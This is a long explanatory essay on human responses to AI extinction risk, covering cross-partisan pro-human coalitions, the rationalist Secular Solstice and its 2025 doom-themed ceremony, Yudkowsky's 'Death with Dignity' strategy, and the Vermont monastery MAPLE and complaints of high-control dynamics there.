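Later campaigners named specific opponents. Ekō's mass petition, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), sets "we the people" against "billionaires like Musk and Altman". A related alliance of more than 50 organisations, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, uses the slogan "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition." Russell had tried to avoid this kind of division, promising with his co-signers not to say a word that would appeal to one group rather than another.

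The people in New Orleans also discussed what they wanted to protect. In *Keep the Future Human*, Richardson recalls participants who saw vulnerability, love and dependence on others, as well as reason, as part of what makes someone a person. They worried about despair, particularly among young men, and thought society should offer people purpose and belonging. These concerns go well beyond regulating an industry, which may explain why groups with so little else in common felt comfortable there.

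### How a shared goal might join rival groups

The usual evidence that a shared goal can unite enemies comes from a summer camp experiment. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif ran three such camps between 1949 and 1954. Behavioral Scientist's *Journey to Robbers Cave* explains that he hoped to understand conflict in the wider world. At the last camp, in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma, his team split 22 boys of about eleven into two groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers. After the boys had bonded within their groups, the staff set the groups against each other in contests, and hostility quickly followed.

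The staff next tried to end the conflict, but simply bringing the boys together achieved little. According to Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment*, "superordinate goals", which neither group could reach alone, worked far better. JoVE describes one task in which all the boys had to pull a stuck truck to get it started. They went home on one bus. Sherif's own book on the experiment reports that the share of the Rattlers' friendship choices that went to Eagles rose from about 6% to 36%, and the share of the Eagles' choices that went to Rattlers from about 8% to 23%. That is a large change for a week's work, although most friendships stayed inside the original groups.

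The writer Gina Perry later interviewed some of the boys and searched Sherif's archive. The psychologist Nick Haslam, reviewing Perry's book in the Australian Book Review, reports that Sherif had run a nearly identical study in 1953, then aborted and suppressed it when it did not go to plan. Neatorama's *A Real-life Lord of the Flies* (2018) retells one incident from that camp, in which the boys helped put a fallen tent back up and began to suspect the counsellors instead of turning on each other. Perry also found that Sherif's team had engineered the group dynamics at Robbers Cave. The New Statesman points out that the boys there were all white and middle-class.

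Perry's findings weaken the claim that competition by itself turns children into enemies more than the claim that shared work can reconcile them. Still, researchers willing to steer the quarrel may have steered the reconciliation too. At the 1949 camp, Sherif had united the groups against an outside team, but he later set that method aside because it only produces a larger conflict between larger groups.

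In *All Humanity Is My Ingroup* (2012), Sam McFarland, Matthew Webb and Derek Brown introduced a nine-item questionnaire measuring how closely adults identify with their community, their country and people all over the world. Across ten studies, people who identified more with all humanity cared more about human rights abroad and were more willing to give to international relief. These links held after accounting for differences in general empathy.

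Nancy Buchan and colleagues (2011), in *Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation*, tested people's behaviour with real money in six countries, including the United States, Russia and Iran. Players could keep each token, put it in a local pool or put it in a world pool that they shared with strangers abroad. The experimenters tripled whatever went into the world pool and divided it among twelve people:

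giver's return on one token = 3/12 = 0.25

return to all twelve players = 3

A selfish player keeps everything, although everyone would be better off if everyone gave. People who identified with the world as a whole gave more to the world pool, even after the researchers accounted for how much each person expected others to give. So the identity is real, and some people will pay to act on it. But both projects mostly measured a feeling people already had, so they don't show whether a declaration or a speech can create it.

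AI also differs from the truck because every boy could see that the truck was stuck, and none of them stood to gain if it stayed that way. People still disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is, and the company or country that builds it first may expect an enormous reward. The prospect of that reward gives a leader a much stronger incentive to defect than a quarter of a token does.

### Whether such a calling changes what gets built

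FLI has tried appealing to the people who build AI. In 2017 it gathered more than 100 technology leaders at Asilomar, California, to write 23 principles for beneficial AI. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed them, and all three went on to lead companies racing to build the most capable systems. In 2023 FLI asked every laboratory to pause training its most advanced models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Musk, who then founded his own AI company, as Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) recounts. The signers may well have been sincere, but they still had reasons to race, which is why Aguirre now looks to the public and the government to restrain them.

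British abolitionists used the same kind of appeal with more success. From 1787 they circulated Josiah Wedgwood's medallion of a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" They combined this claim of common humanity with a specific demand, an end to the slave trade, and with actions that ordinary households could take. Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions, and one campaigner estimated that about 300,000 gave up West Indian sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law abolishing slavery in most of the empire.

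The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that suppressing the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years. Revolts by enslaved people in Saint-Domingue and Jamaica added to the pressure for abolition by making slavery look dangerous as well as wrong. It is encouraging that a country accepted such an expense for a moral cause, but the campaign took 46 years, which is discouraging if action on AI has to be fast. Parliament could also outlaw slavery in British colonies without waiting for its rivals, whereas one country's ban on superintelligence would not stop another country from building it.

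The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s responded to a danger more like that of AI. Its founder, Randall Forsberg, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to verify that the other had stopped. In June 1982 perhaps a million people rallied in New York, and that year voters in nine of the ten states with a freeze measure on the ballot approved it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate refused to pass one. Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in the 1984 presidential election.

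The freeze never happened, but Reagan signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Historians still argue about how much credit belongs to the protesters and how much to Mikhail Gorbachev. The scientists' conferences that followed Russell's appeal worked more quietly and won a share of the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The best-supported claim for these movements is that they made restraint easier for leaders who had other reasons to want it. Something similar may have happened in September 2026, when several heads of AI companies endorsed a slower pace. But Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the decision came amid alarming AI-driven security breaches, which could have persuaded the executives without any appeal to humanity.

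### Polls, votes and sacrifices

Likely US voters broadly agreed on how AI should develop in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), an online survey of 1,004 people. Given two visions to choose from, 80% chose the one in which AI serves people, children and privacy have strong protection, and companies answer for the harm they cause, while 10% chose the one in which progress moves fast with few heavy rules and markets decide what works. Among Trump voters, 73% chose the first. In a separate question, 69% of all respondents wanted a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and 9% disagreed.

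The first vision combines several popular things without mentioning any tradeoffs, so the answers don't show whether voters would give up economic growth or a lead over China to get them. The 73% in the Quinnipiac poll who were concerned about human survival did not have to give up anything either.

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, lost a congressional primary in June that centred on AI safety. The industry's side was well funded, since the AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* had reported a $100 million political network for the midterms. Curi reports that some campaigners still hoped in September to turn public worry about AI into votes at the midterms. But much of that worry was about jobs, the environment, the cost of living, mental health and children's safety, which voters can worry about as parents or workers without thinking of themselves as members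 of a species.

People on the left and right find it harder to work together than to vote the same way. In March 2026 a group called Humans First filled a New York church hall with dozens of people from both sides. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that exactly a month later the group relaunched as "grassroots conservatives" in favour of an "America First AI policy". Its new leader, Amy Kremer, said the original idea was great in theory, but that left and right operate in completely different ways. Some Trump allies suspected the group was a front for effective altruist donors because it had grown out of a Center for AI Safety project. Kremer denied taking money from such donors.

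FLI's coalition held together better, perhaps because it asked its members to appear together in public rather than work together in an office. On 15 September 2026, Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders both appeared at its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day.

A few people have made considerable sacrifices. Coxon, who spoke at the Assembly, had left a job at Anthropic over the danger. RealClearBooks' *Inside the AI Resistance* (2026) opens with the activist Guido Reichstadter beginning a hunger strike, alone, outside the same company in September 2025. A strong shared identity would produce sacrifices like these, but they are still rare enough for journalists to profile people individually, and nobody has counted how many others would do the same.

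### Who is left out

Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House call FLI's work doomerism that will hand the AI race to China. Their criticism points to a real weakness in unity that depends on an opponent. A movement that defines "human" against American technology companies gives a Chinese engineer no particular reason to join, and the Pro-Human AI Coalition's international work is with countries other than the United States and China. Supporters can reply that they oppose a course of action, which anyone can abandon, and Suleyman's signature suggests that people who build AI can change sides. That reply fits the declaration better than a petition that names two men as the problem.

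Others find the principles too vague to govern anything. Some are quite specific, such as criminal penalties for executives. But the ban on superintelligence would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" on its safety, and the drafters did not decide who would judge that or how. Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' federation, answers that a movement has to start with a statement of principles and then force the government to act. This is reasonable as long as the allies stay together during the second step. Once there are bills to vote on, people who agree about humanity will have to trade one law for another. Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after talking to a chatbot, has already said that bereaved parents will not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's safety online.

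The declaration also excludes any minds that AI systems may turn out to have. It says that AI must never receive legal personhood and that nobody should design a system that deserves it. The design ban is a serious reply to the objection that this exclusion is unjust, because a being that nobody creates suffers no injustice. There are also practical reasons to deny AI personhood, since a company could blame a legal "person" for harm that the company caused. But if someone builds a deserving system anyway, perhaps without realising it, the declaration would still deny it personhood, however strong its claim. Abolitionists used their medallion to ask viewers to recognise someone whom the law treated as property. The cases differ because there is real doubt about whether machines have an inner life, while the humanity of enslaved people was never in doubt. Still, organisers who rely on the word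 "human" to keep Bannon and Sanders in one coalition have little reason to examine that doubt closely.

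## The Secular Solstice and other rituals for a possible end

The pro-human coalition asks people to sign a set of principles but doesn't replace their existing holidays. Most rationalists weren't religious, so they created their own holiday, the Secular Solstice. One evening in December 2011, Raymond Arnold and 19 friends squeezed into a New York apartment full of plasma balls, oil lamps and lightsabers to try out its first songs and speeches.

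Maia Werbos, in *Solstice, Then And Now*, recalls Arnold testing the songs on a larger group early in 2012. Arnold explained that he wanted something like his family's holiday celebrations that also matched his values and beliefs. Werbos adds that a more accurate holiday had to be more depressing, because humans are alone in the universe, with "only nothingness above". The consolation is that they can help each other through the winter. Arnold also wanted a feeling of sacredness, and he told Religion News Service that the rationalists' ideas about the far future had "radically expanded" how much of it he could feel.

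The first official Solstice followed in 2013. *The Bay Area Solstice* gives an expected attendance of about 80 for the 2014 event in Oakland, and *2016 Bay Area Winter Solstice* (2016) gives a planned attendance of 300. Rationalists in other cities and countries now hold their own, some very small. In *Retrospective on Copenhagen Secular Solstice 2025*, the host describes 12 people around a living-room table, with a laptop showing the lyrics. Arnold once hoped that atheists and sceptics everywhere would adopt the holiday, but he acknowledges that it has largely remained a rationalist one.

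### From light to dark and back

The date suits the message. In *Why Solstice?*, a speech for the Boston event, James Babcock points out that the days lengthen after the solstice but the cold lasts for months, and people who had not prepared could starve before spring. Some who had prepared starved anyway, because nature is neutral. Babcock's example of a good response is Stonehenge. Its builders needed to know when the sun would return, and a made-up answer would not have helped them, so they dragged 25-ton stones about 25 miles and lined them up to predict the solstices.

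A Solstice begins cheerfully, often with a singalong. The songs and speeches then grow darker as the organisers lower the lights. *This is a Dawn [Solstice 2014]* (2014) describes an early Bay Area version in which everybody held a candle. People told personal stories and put out their candles until one flame was left. Someone told a sombre story, and everybody sat in silence before the light slowly came back. Organisers call the low point the Moment of Darkness and the last part Dawn. *Secular Solstice Roundup 2025* (2025) sums up Dawn in the line "The light returns because we make it return."

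Group singing takes some planning, because most of the audience hears these songs once a year at most. A Boston organiser, commenting on *General thoughts on Secular Solstice*, says the songs that work have very simple tunes, enough verses for people to learn them while singing, or lines that the audience sings back to a leader. The centrepiece is Arnold's "Brighter than Today", a song about the invention of fire.

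The reading most closely associated with the Moment of Darkness is "Beyond the Reach of God", which Yudkowsky published on 4 October 2008, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Beyond the Reach of God*. It compares a universe where God tolerates a lot but intervenes when things get bad enough with one where fixed rules alone determine how each moment follows from the last. Yudkowsky uses Conway's Game of Life as a model for the second universe. The game is a grid of squares that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on.

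If such a grid produced creatures that could suffer, God could reach into any computer running the game and rescue them. But not even God could change the mathematical answer to what would happen if the rules ran undisturbed. Innocent creatures could then die horribly, because no rule forbids it. Yudkowsky then asks whether our universe looks more like the one where God intervenes or the one where the rules run undisturbed.

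Yudkowsky was writing for atheists who still felt that certain outcomes were not allowed. They might trust that technology or democracy would never lead to anything really terrible. He had once felt the same about human extinction. His argument removes the guarantee that humanity will survive, but it doesn't establish how likely extinction is. He also suggested that readers who mostly wanted to be happy should not dwell on this, and that he was writing for people with something to protect. Both kinds of people hear the reading at a Solstice.

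### How AI entered the programme

Solstice events dealt with human extinction before AI became the main reason to expect it. In *Eternal Winter, Endless Light*, Arnold spoke about moving to California and soon afterwards hearing that North Korea had missiles that could reach the west coast. In Boston, Babcock used the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft's monsters as stand-ins. Like Santa Claus, they served as ridiculous figures who paid tribute to the ideas that make AI and existential risk important.

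Werbos dates the change to the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Every year since then, many in the community have thought the world looked more likely to end soon, and organisers have added pieces about finding meaning in limited time. Werbos wants people to appreciate what they have and put everything into stopping extinction, without glorifying it.

The belief that AI will probably kill everyone was hard to fit into the old ceremony. The opening speech of the Bay Area's 2022 Solstice, *Introduction (Bay 2022)* (2022), joked that the world had been faking us out with "sham apocalypses" for 5,012 years, because each winter seems to kill everything and then spring comes. The ceremony follows the same pattern and promises a dawn, but someone who holds this belief doesn't expect a recovery.

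Arnold had reached that point himself. In *Future Proofing Solstice*, posted a few days before the 2025 event, he wrote that the ceremony had stopped helping him in the way he wanted once he put the probability of doom above 50%. He saw two honest options. He could tell the audience that they would not look closely at the question of survival, because he didn't know a healthy way for 500 people to do so if the answer was no. Or he could work out how to do it well, which he had been thinking about for three years.

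One commenter doubted that there was any healthy way to face a possible end, just as there is no healthy way to be in a car crash. Another replied that people in besieged cities and encircled armies have often had to keep working while expecting to die, and that some handled it better than others. A third mentioned the seed bank staff in the siege of Leningrad, who drew on honour and on what their work would mean for later generations, but added that such appeals help people who have a job to do. It is less clear how they would help someone who can't do anything about AI.

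### The Bay Area Solstice of 6 December 2025

Arnold had let other people run the Bay Area event for years, but took it back for 2025. It filled the Freight, a 490-seat music venue in Berkeley, at a suggested ticket price of $35, according to *Berkeley Solstice Weekend*. The guest list included researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the nonprofits that study AI risk. Organisers handed out strings of battery-powered fairy lights in the lobby. A live band and a 28-person choir, named the Bayesian Choir after the mathematician Thomas Bayes, led the singing.

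The evening opened with Monty Python's "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life". Arnold explained how the carol "Do You Hear What I Hear?" came out of the Cold War, and another speaker described having a dead friend's body frozen in the hope of reviving them later. The chandeliers dimmed a little with each darker piece. Then Arnold sat in the dark on the edge of the stage and told the audience, his voice breaking, "I don't think we're gonna make it." He said this could be the last Solstice, and a song called "The Last Lifeboat" followed. After that the songs became more defiant, the lights brightened and people switched their fairy lights back on.

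About two hours in, the AI safety researcher and YouTuber Robert Miles read an adaptation of C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay about the atomic bomb. Lewis wrote that if the bomb was coming, it should find his readers doing sensible, human things. Miles asked that AI find us "working or teaching, singing, playing with children, calling our elected representative". Lewis, a Christian, had begun his list with praying. Calling a representative also changes the advice a little, because it is a way to try to stop AI from arriving, while the other items are ways to live well until it does.

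Several people then described how they lived in a possibly doomed world. Yudkowsky stood up and said, "Going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue." Arnold asked him to write down what he meant, and he wrote *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, which gives three methods. As an author, Yudkowsky thinks it is a cliché for a character to go mad as doom approaches, and he declines to be that character. He also remembers that the end of the world is not about him. Finally, he decides to stay sane, which in practice means never rehearsing a breakdown as the natural thing to expect of himself. He thought hardly anyone else could copy these methods. By "skill issue" he meant that the problem might be solvable, and he did not want people to feel bad for not having solved it.

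A commenter replied that people often struggle because they have built their sense of meaning on leaving a mark on a lasting world. They may be calm and still have no idea what a sane response would be. Yudkowsky's methods help people avoid melodrama but don't tell them how to spend the time left.

Arnold explained in *Follow-through on Bay Solstice* (2025) that he had also looked for a speaker to say that they were not working on AI risk at all, and that this was a legitimate choice. He approached several people, but none felt that the mood of the event suited them. So the audience heard from people who had found a purpose in fighting the danger, but not from anyone who had decided to live without such a purpose.

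He also cut a part in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would have read the script and written about what it lacked. In a trial run, Claude chose the dull daily work of trying to solve a problem without knowing whether you will succeed. Arnold thought the song Claude wrote was poor but agreed that the script was missing this subject. The evening ended with his own "Five Thousand Years", in which people leave Earth and wave goodbye to a dying sun.

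### How people took it

Arnold had tried to limit the harm. He held three rehearsals and invited people he expected to dislike the theme. Half an hour before the start, he was still rewriting a speech with one of them. He told the audience they could step outside during the dark part, and planned a quiet conversation around a firepit afterwards. He also offered a refund to anyone who left feeling worse.

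According to Arnold, a small minority reported feeling "alienated" or "annoyed", while many others were moved and some called the event healing. Amanda Luce, who had worried beforehand that it would shut out newcomers, wrote afterwards that it had been for "the AI Doomers" and that people sometimes need a ritual of their own. Another attendee, who had left the 2024 Solstice defiant and ready to do more, left this one angry and sad and called it "Depression as a service", but was glad Arnold had tried it. Some people walked out halfway and missed the part meant to lift their spirits again. Arnold thought his biggest mistake was not telling them, when the dark part began, that the uplifting part was coming.

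These reports are weak evidence. The proportions come from Arnold, and people who walked out may be the least likely to fill in a form, though he specifically asked them to. Nobody seems to have checked how the audience felt a month later.

One critic who stayed away from the Solstice said that rationalists are fixated on pessimism and that people gain status at the event by being sad in front of everyone. Arnold took this seriously. He thinks the community's gloomy predictions have been roughly accurate, but he remembers that rationalists who were right to lock down early in the Covid pandemic were still following overcautious rules a year later. A yearly ceremony of grief could likewise keep people gloomy after the reasons for gloom have passed.

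Arnold does not want the theme to become a tradition. He thought it had to happen once, because many people were carrying grief they had not dealt with, but told Religion News Service that repeating it would not "actually be healthy". His feedback form asked for volunteers to run later Bay Area events, and the organisers for December 2026 are free to choose another subject. Ozy Brennan had a different subject in 2024, building the Solstice around the everyday lives of people who don't expect to shape the future. Some of those who did hope to shape it felt that the event wasn't for them.

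### Death with Dignity

Yudkowsky had already offered a way to keep working without hope. On 1 April 2022 he announced on LessWrong a new strategy called "Death with Dignity" for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he had co-founded and which had since turned to alignment. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and would barely try. He wanted to address the problem of motivation. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* explains that people who care about a goal but see no decent chance of reaching it often do nothing, instead of whatever would give them the best chance. They may stay in bed or spend their salaries on short-term pleasures.

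Yudkowsky's answer was to aim at something people could actually get. He defined a unit of dignity using humanity's odds of survival, where p is the probability that humanity survives:

log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

Raising p from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one bit to this figure, as does raising it from 50% to 67%, which doubles the odds from 1:1 to 2:1. On the ordinary scale the first improvement is a tenth of a percentage point and can seem hardly worth the effort, but on Yudkowsky's scale it counts as much as the second. The log odds rise whenever p rises, so someone who knows which of two plans gives humanity the better chance will choose it on either scale, but Yudkowsky's scale makes the work feel more rewarding when p is tiny.

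He attached conditions. People should go on living mentally in the world they believe is real, however bad it looks, and not base their plans on a comfortable assumption that is probably false. They should not lie to keep others calm. They should not do anything unethical in desperation, since it almost certainly wouldn't save the world. He thought that if an unexpected chance appeared, only people who had kept these habits would be ready to use it.

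In the 1990s, too, Yudkowsky had a purpose that barely depended on the odds, but it was to build superintelligence, and he could accept that humanity might not survive it. By 2022 his whole aim was human survival, and pursuing it also meant continuing to look at the odds without drawing motivation from them.

Daniel Speyer also takes this up in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for the Solstice. He starts from "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens something unimaginably terrible if you refuse. The threat is almost certainly empty, but multiplying its tiny probability by a large enough harm seems to mean you should pay. Speyer argues that hope can lead to the same mistake. If humanity's chances are minute, you would be making it by devoting your life to them because the future could be so wonderful, and you might lose your last chance to enjoy yourself.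 Speyer doubts that the chances are that low, given how much is unknown. He then reads from "Death with Dignity", says that he can't tell how seriously Yudkowsky meant it, and offers it to the audience as "an option".

By posting on April Fools' Day, Yudkowsky had left open whether he was serious. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, thinks most of it was serious, having heard Yudkowsky say nearly all of it on other dates. Ladish agrees with the strategy but finds the name "demotivating and depressing". In ordinary use, dying with dignity means that a terminally ill patient stops fighting, and a technical definition will not remove that association. Ladish prefers "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which cards (the "outs") could still win the game, and plays as if one will come, knowing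 that it probably won't.

This keeps hope as a motive, and for many people it probably works better. It also brings back the risk that Yudkowsky was trying to avoid, since someone who badly wants an out may convince themselves that they see one. Ladish admits this but answers that a player who has no outs should start looking for some.

*Dying Outside Part 2*, another Solstice speech, treats despair as an error of reasoning. It refers to the programmer Hal Finney, who wrote on LessWrong about his fatal illness. It describes denial as failing to change your beliefs when bad news comes, and despair as changing them too much, since you will still wake up tomorrow with a day to use. This is a good reply to someone who has concluded that nothing is worth doing, but it is less useful to someone who is grieving, because grief can be proportionate to the news and still stop a person from working.

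### A Christian at the Solstice

Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote *General thoughts on Secular Solstice*, worked at an AI safety office, lived in a rationalist group house and went to church every week. He attended the Berkeley Solstice in December 2023, when the theme was whether humanity would survive. Some regulars told Arnold that the event was not dark enough, while Heninger mainly objected to how it conveyed darkness to the audience.

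Heninger thought the speakers were much more pessimistic than the audience and treated the danger from AI as common knowledge without arguing for it. People often believe what those around them seem to find normal, and few people influence that more than the speakers at a community's biggest event. Heninger called this a "Dark Art of Persuasion". He guessed that the typical person in the room put the chance of AI doom at about 25%, compared with about 5% for AI researchers and 0.5% for forecasters. These figures are rough, but Arnold's estimate for 2025 also suggests a gap between speakers and audience, since he expected fewer than a quarter of the audience to share his pessimism.

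A Boston organiser replied that the Solstice presupposes a worldview without arguing for it, and that this is essential to the event. The organiser said a Christian was bound to feel out of place, because the Solstice teaches that everything may not be all right in the end, as Christianity promises. This is a fair defence of presupposing a universe without God. It doesn't answer Heninger's complaint about AI, because a person can believe that nothing protects humanity and still think the danger from AI is one in a thousand.

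Arnold came closer to accepting the point. After the 2025 event he wrote that organisers should not use a ritual with a "somewhat-hypnotic arc" to shape what people believe, and that he had wanted to help people grieve in advance without persuading them of anything. Probably no one can do one without the other. When the founder of the holiday tells 500 people in a breaking voice that he doesn't think they will make it, many will reasonably give some weight to the belief of someone they respect. Experiments suggest that people who sing together feel closer afterwards, which could make it even harder to disagree. *2025 Boston Solstice, Dec 27* (2025) at least warned newcomers to expect "some social pressure to join in the singing". Heninger did not sing, partly because he dislikes singing things he disagrees with.

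He also noticed a series of small insults to religion. In "Brighter than Today", the woman who invents fire has to defy a religious community that tries to silence her, although nobody knows what religion was like at the time, or whether there was any. Heninger wanted the organisers to remove such villains and acknowledge that they had modelled the event on a Protestant service. One commenter replied that hostility to religion is a feature of the community. Others thought rationalists could reject religion without being rude. Organisers had already dropped a false claim that the Church tortured Galileo and a verse accusing preachers of welcoming new diseases. They also face pressure from the other side. Many people once objected to holding the Solstice in a beautiful church because it had a large cross that nobody could move.

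Heninger's last objection was to the hopes expressed at the Solstice. Along with warnings of death by AI, the evening included celebrations of a future in which people upload their minds and a programmer takes the Sun apart to build computers. He doubted that most of the public would want this, and pointed out that the same vision inspires many of the people building dangerous AI. He suggested that people who come to believe "your hopes are killing you" might consider having different ones.

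A person can consistently want what an aligned superintelligence could do and fear an unaligned one, just as a patient can long for a cure and refuse an untested drug. But one commenter, who otherwise loved the event, saw a more practical problem with "The Great Transhumanist Future". The song calls for dismantling the Sun within twenty years with the help of a "big old computer". The commenter suggested singing about Alpha Centauri instead, for the sake of people who want to keep living on Earth, but was more worried about the deadline. People who hope to see such a future in their own lifetimes have a reason to want powerful AI soon, which conflicts with the message of the rest of the evening.

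## New religions and monastic training as a response, and their harms

Heninger's suggestion that rationalists might need different hopes is hard to act on, because people can't just decide what to hope for. Religions have changed what people want before, and some people who fear AI think a new faith or monastic training could do it again. The most ambitious attempt is the Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth (MAPLE), a Buddhist monastery in rural Vermont. One former resident calls going there the best decision of their life, but also calls MAPLE a high-control group, meaning one that governs its members' conduct, information, thoughts and feelings so closely that it is very hard to dissent or leave.

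### The argument for training saints

*Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community* (2025), a LessWrong post by someone who writes as herschel, carefully explains the reasoning. Herschel lived at MAPLE for two years from 2019, returned for six months in 2022 and worked for it remotely throughout 2023, but doesn't expect MAPLE to succeed.

Herschel argues that nobody wants the AI race to end in human extinction, yet nobody in the race seems able to choose anything else, because the incentives all push in the same direction. Getting out would take people who aren't moved by those incentives, and monasteries have some record of producing them. Humans invented monasticism independently at least three times, by herschel's count, and a small but fairly steady minority of monks become what herschel calls saints, people whose virtue can be recognised even outside their religion. Because the old monasteries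 are conservative and premodern, herschel thinks somebody has to build a new one whose saints understand existential risk.

*The Case for MAPLE* (Goldenberg, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from a different starting point. Goldenberg argues that one root cause of existential risk is a basic bias in the human mind, and that the rationalists were right to look for the problem there but their techniques were not enough to fix it. In Goldenberg's view, the spiritual attainment that monastic traditions cultivate can fix it. Goldenberg has lived at MAPLE for over five years and was once its head of operations.

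A commenter on herschel's post, who had stayed at MAPLE as an AI fellow, emphasizes doctrine instead. The commenter says MAPLE is designing a trustworthy religion and will later offer it to "cyborgs", people who use AI so heavily that it becomes part of how they think. In the commenter's view, cyborgs may gain a great deal of power and also become lonely and confused, since they will be the first to find that older ways of making sense of life no longer help. The commenter expects everyone else to be safer if cyborgs then adopt a compassionate religion. *Why Buddhism and AI?* adds that the conversation about AI is already religious, because talk of godlike intelligence is talk of salvation, and that Buddhism can contribute its own path to liberation.

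The premise about incentives is plausible, but it makes the rest of the argument harder to defend. If companies race because their rivals will, a researcher who becomes a saint and refuses to take part may lose the job to someone less scrupulous. Coxon's resignation did not stop Anthropic. The same pressures affect who rises to the top of a company. So either people who already hold power would have to become virtuous, or enough employees would have to do so at once that their employers could not replace them.

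The historical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Herschel grants that laypeople learn whom to venerate from the same culture that supports the monasteries, although this doesn't explain why strangers to that culture admire the same people. But we remember Francis of Assisi and have forgotten most of the friars who took the same vows and stayed much as they were. Some saints were probably remarkable before they began the training. Measuring what the training adds would require comparing monks with similar people who never entered a monastery, and the lives of the saints don't include those people.

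Another commenter disputed the last step, arguing that very inspiring people rarely started out by training to be inspiring, and that MAPLE's graduates wouldn't be famous, powerful or especially skilled. Herschel replied that many religious leaders did train in established institutions, and that musicians are coached in every part of performance. This answers the first objection but doesn't explain how a virtuous person with no particular position would change what a government or an AI company does. MAPLE often cites the Quakers' role in ending slavery, though herschel gives more of the credit to economic incentives.

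### Whether there is time

In October 2025 a LessWrong writer explained why he was not starting a religion around AI, although he thought religious drives lay behind much of the AI race. He did not think a religion could get going in the five or ten years before superintelligence might arrive. He would have given the idea more thought if the timescale were thirty years. He was also hopeful that people could win a pause in AI development without a new religion.

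Early Christianity's growth rate supports his view. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated it at about 40% a decade. At that rate, a community of 35 people, roughly MAPLE's size at its peak, would have 49 members after ten years.

The writer also argued that a devout person's main goal is to become a certain kind of person, rather than to bring about some result in the world. A community of such people can gain influence only by converting others, and it will never convert everyone. Meanwhile, people willing to sacrifice their values for military or economic power will take it.

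This goes too far as a general rule about religions. Joseph Smith founded the Mormon church in 1830, and about twenty years later his successor was governor of Utah Territory. Muslims ruled an empire within a generation of Muhammad's death. Both religions placed great importance on what sort of person a believer became. But even these unusually quick successes took more time than the writer thought was available, and neither depended on persuading a few engineers in a rich and sceptical country.

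The shortage of time is a weaker objection to a plan to train a few dozen people who are already well placed, since a founder of an AI company could in principle have a change of heart on a ten-day retreat. But MAPLE would need to attract such people, and herschel thinks its residents, with the probable exception of one AI researcher, don't understand AI or the incentives behind it well enough to do anything useful. Herschel sees no plausible way for the plan to work in the time left.

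The October writer also wrote that religions often fail to put trustworthy people in charge even of their own organisations, and that the privacy of monastic life and confession can hide abuse. This worry applies to a monastery of any size.

### Soryu Forall and his teaching

Soryu Forall founded MAPLE more than 15 years ago, after long training in Asian monasteries, and remains its head teacher. Many hundreds of people have since spent months or years there. Developmental Spaces' directory entry *Monastic Academy* describes MAPLE's aim as building trustworthy systems "for human and artificial intelligence". The curriculum follows a Mahayana Buddhist text that divides the path to liberation into ten stages. MAPLE has also offered a residency for people who work on AI.

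A commenter on herschel's post says that Forall has, as far as they know, some permission to teach but not "transmission", the formal recognition of enlightenment that Zen teachers normally hold. A teacher receives it from another who received it the same way, in a chain that Zen traces back to the Buddha. MAPLE doesn't claim otherwise and is careful not to call itself Zen. Teachers with transmission have done terrible things too, but a student who begins to doubt one can at least ask what that teacher's own teachers think.

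Forall's teaching on AI centres on the "cyborgregore" or "cybregore", his name for the collective mind of all AI systems. In occult writing, an egregore is a being that a group creates by thinking together, and rationalists use the word more loosely for any collective that seems to have aims of its own. Hubbard's letter *The High Control Dynamics at MAPLE* (2026) reports that Forall said he had entered a meditative state deep enough to read this mind, and that he told residents AI systems were "definitely suffering". According to Hubbard, he also teaches that only MAPLE can cultivate a "cyborg guru" wise enough to guide the others. Hubbard remembers MAPLE's goal being described in 2023 as a superintelligence that would "turn the world into a monastery". Residents told one another that in practice this would mean making Forall's mind into a kind of AI god.

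Goldenberg objected in the comments that "cybregore" was just "a useful word for something that clearly needs a name". Hubbard accepted that the theory could be useful without mysticism and changed "semi-supernatural deity" to "semi-supernatural entity", but said that Forall's claim to have made contact was a separate matter. Another commenter then quoted a story from MAPLE's website in which a resident, who took the idea quite literally, describes merging with "the mind of the machine", failing to let go of it, and falling ill.

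If others do too, MAPLE has something close to Tylor's spiritual beings, which the Solstice lacks. Whether AI systems can suffer is a real question, but Forall reached his answer in a trance, so nobody else can check it. That is a fair reason to discount his answer, but not MAPLE's fear of extinction, which its residents share with many people who have never meditated.

### Daily life and what people gained

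Hubbard moved to MAPLE in May 2020 and stayed for three and a half years. By this account, for three weeks out of four, residents woke, chanted, meditated, exercised, ate, worked and studied together, and slept about six hours a night. The fourth week was a silent retreat, when they slept about five hours. During the retreat, Forall gave a talk every night, usually about two hours long, and met each person alone almost daily. Residents had one day off a week and 20 days of holiday a year. They also ran the accounts, the kitchen and the fundraising, mostly without pay.

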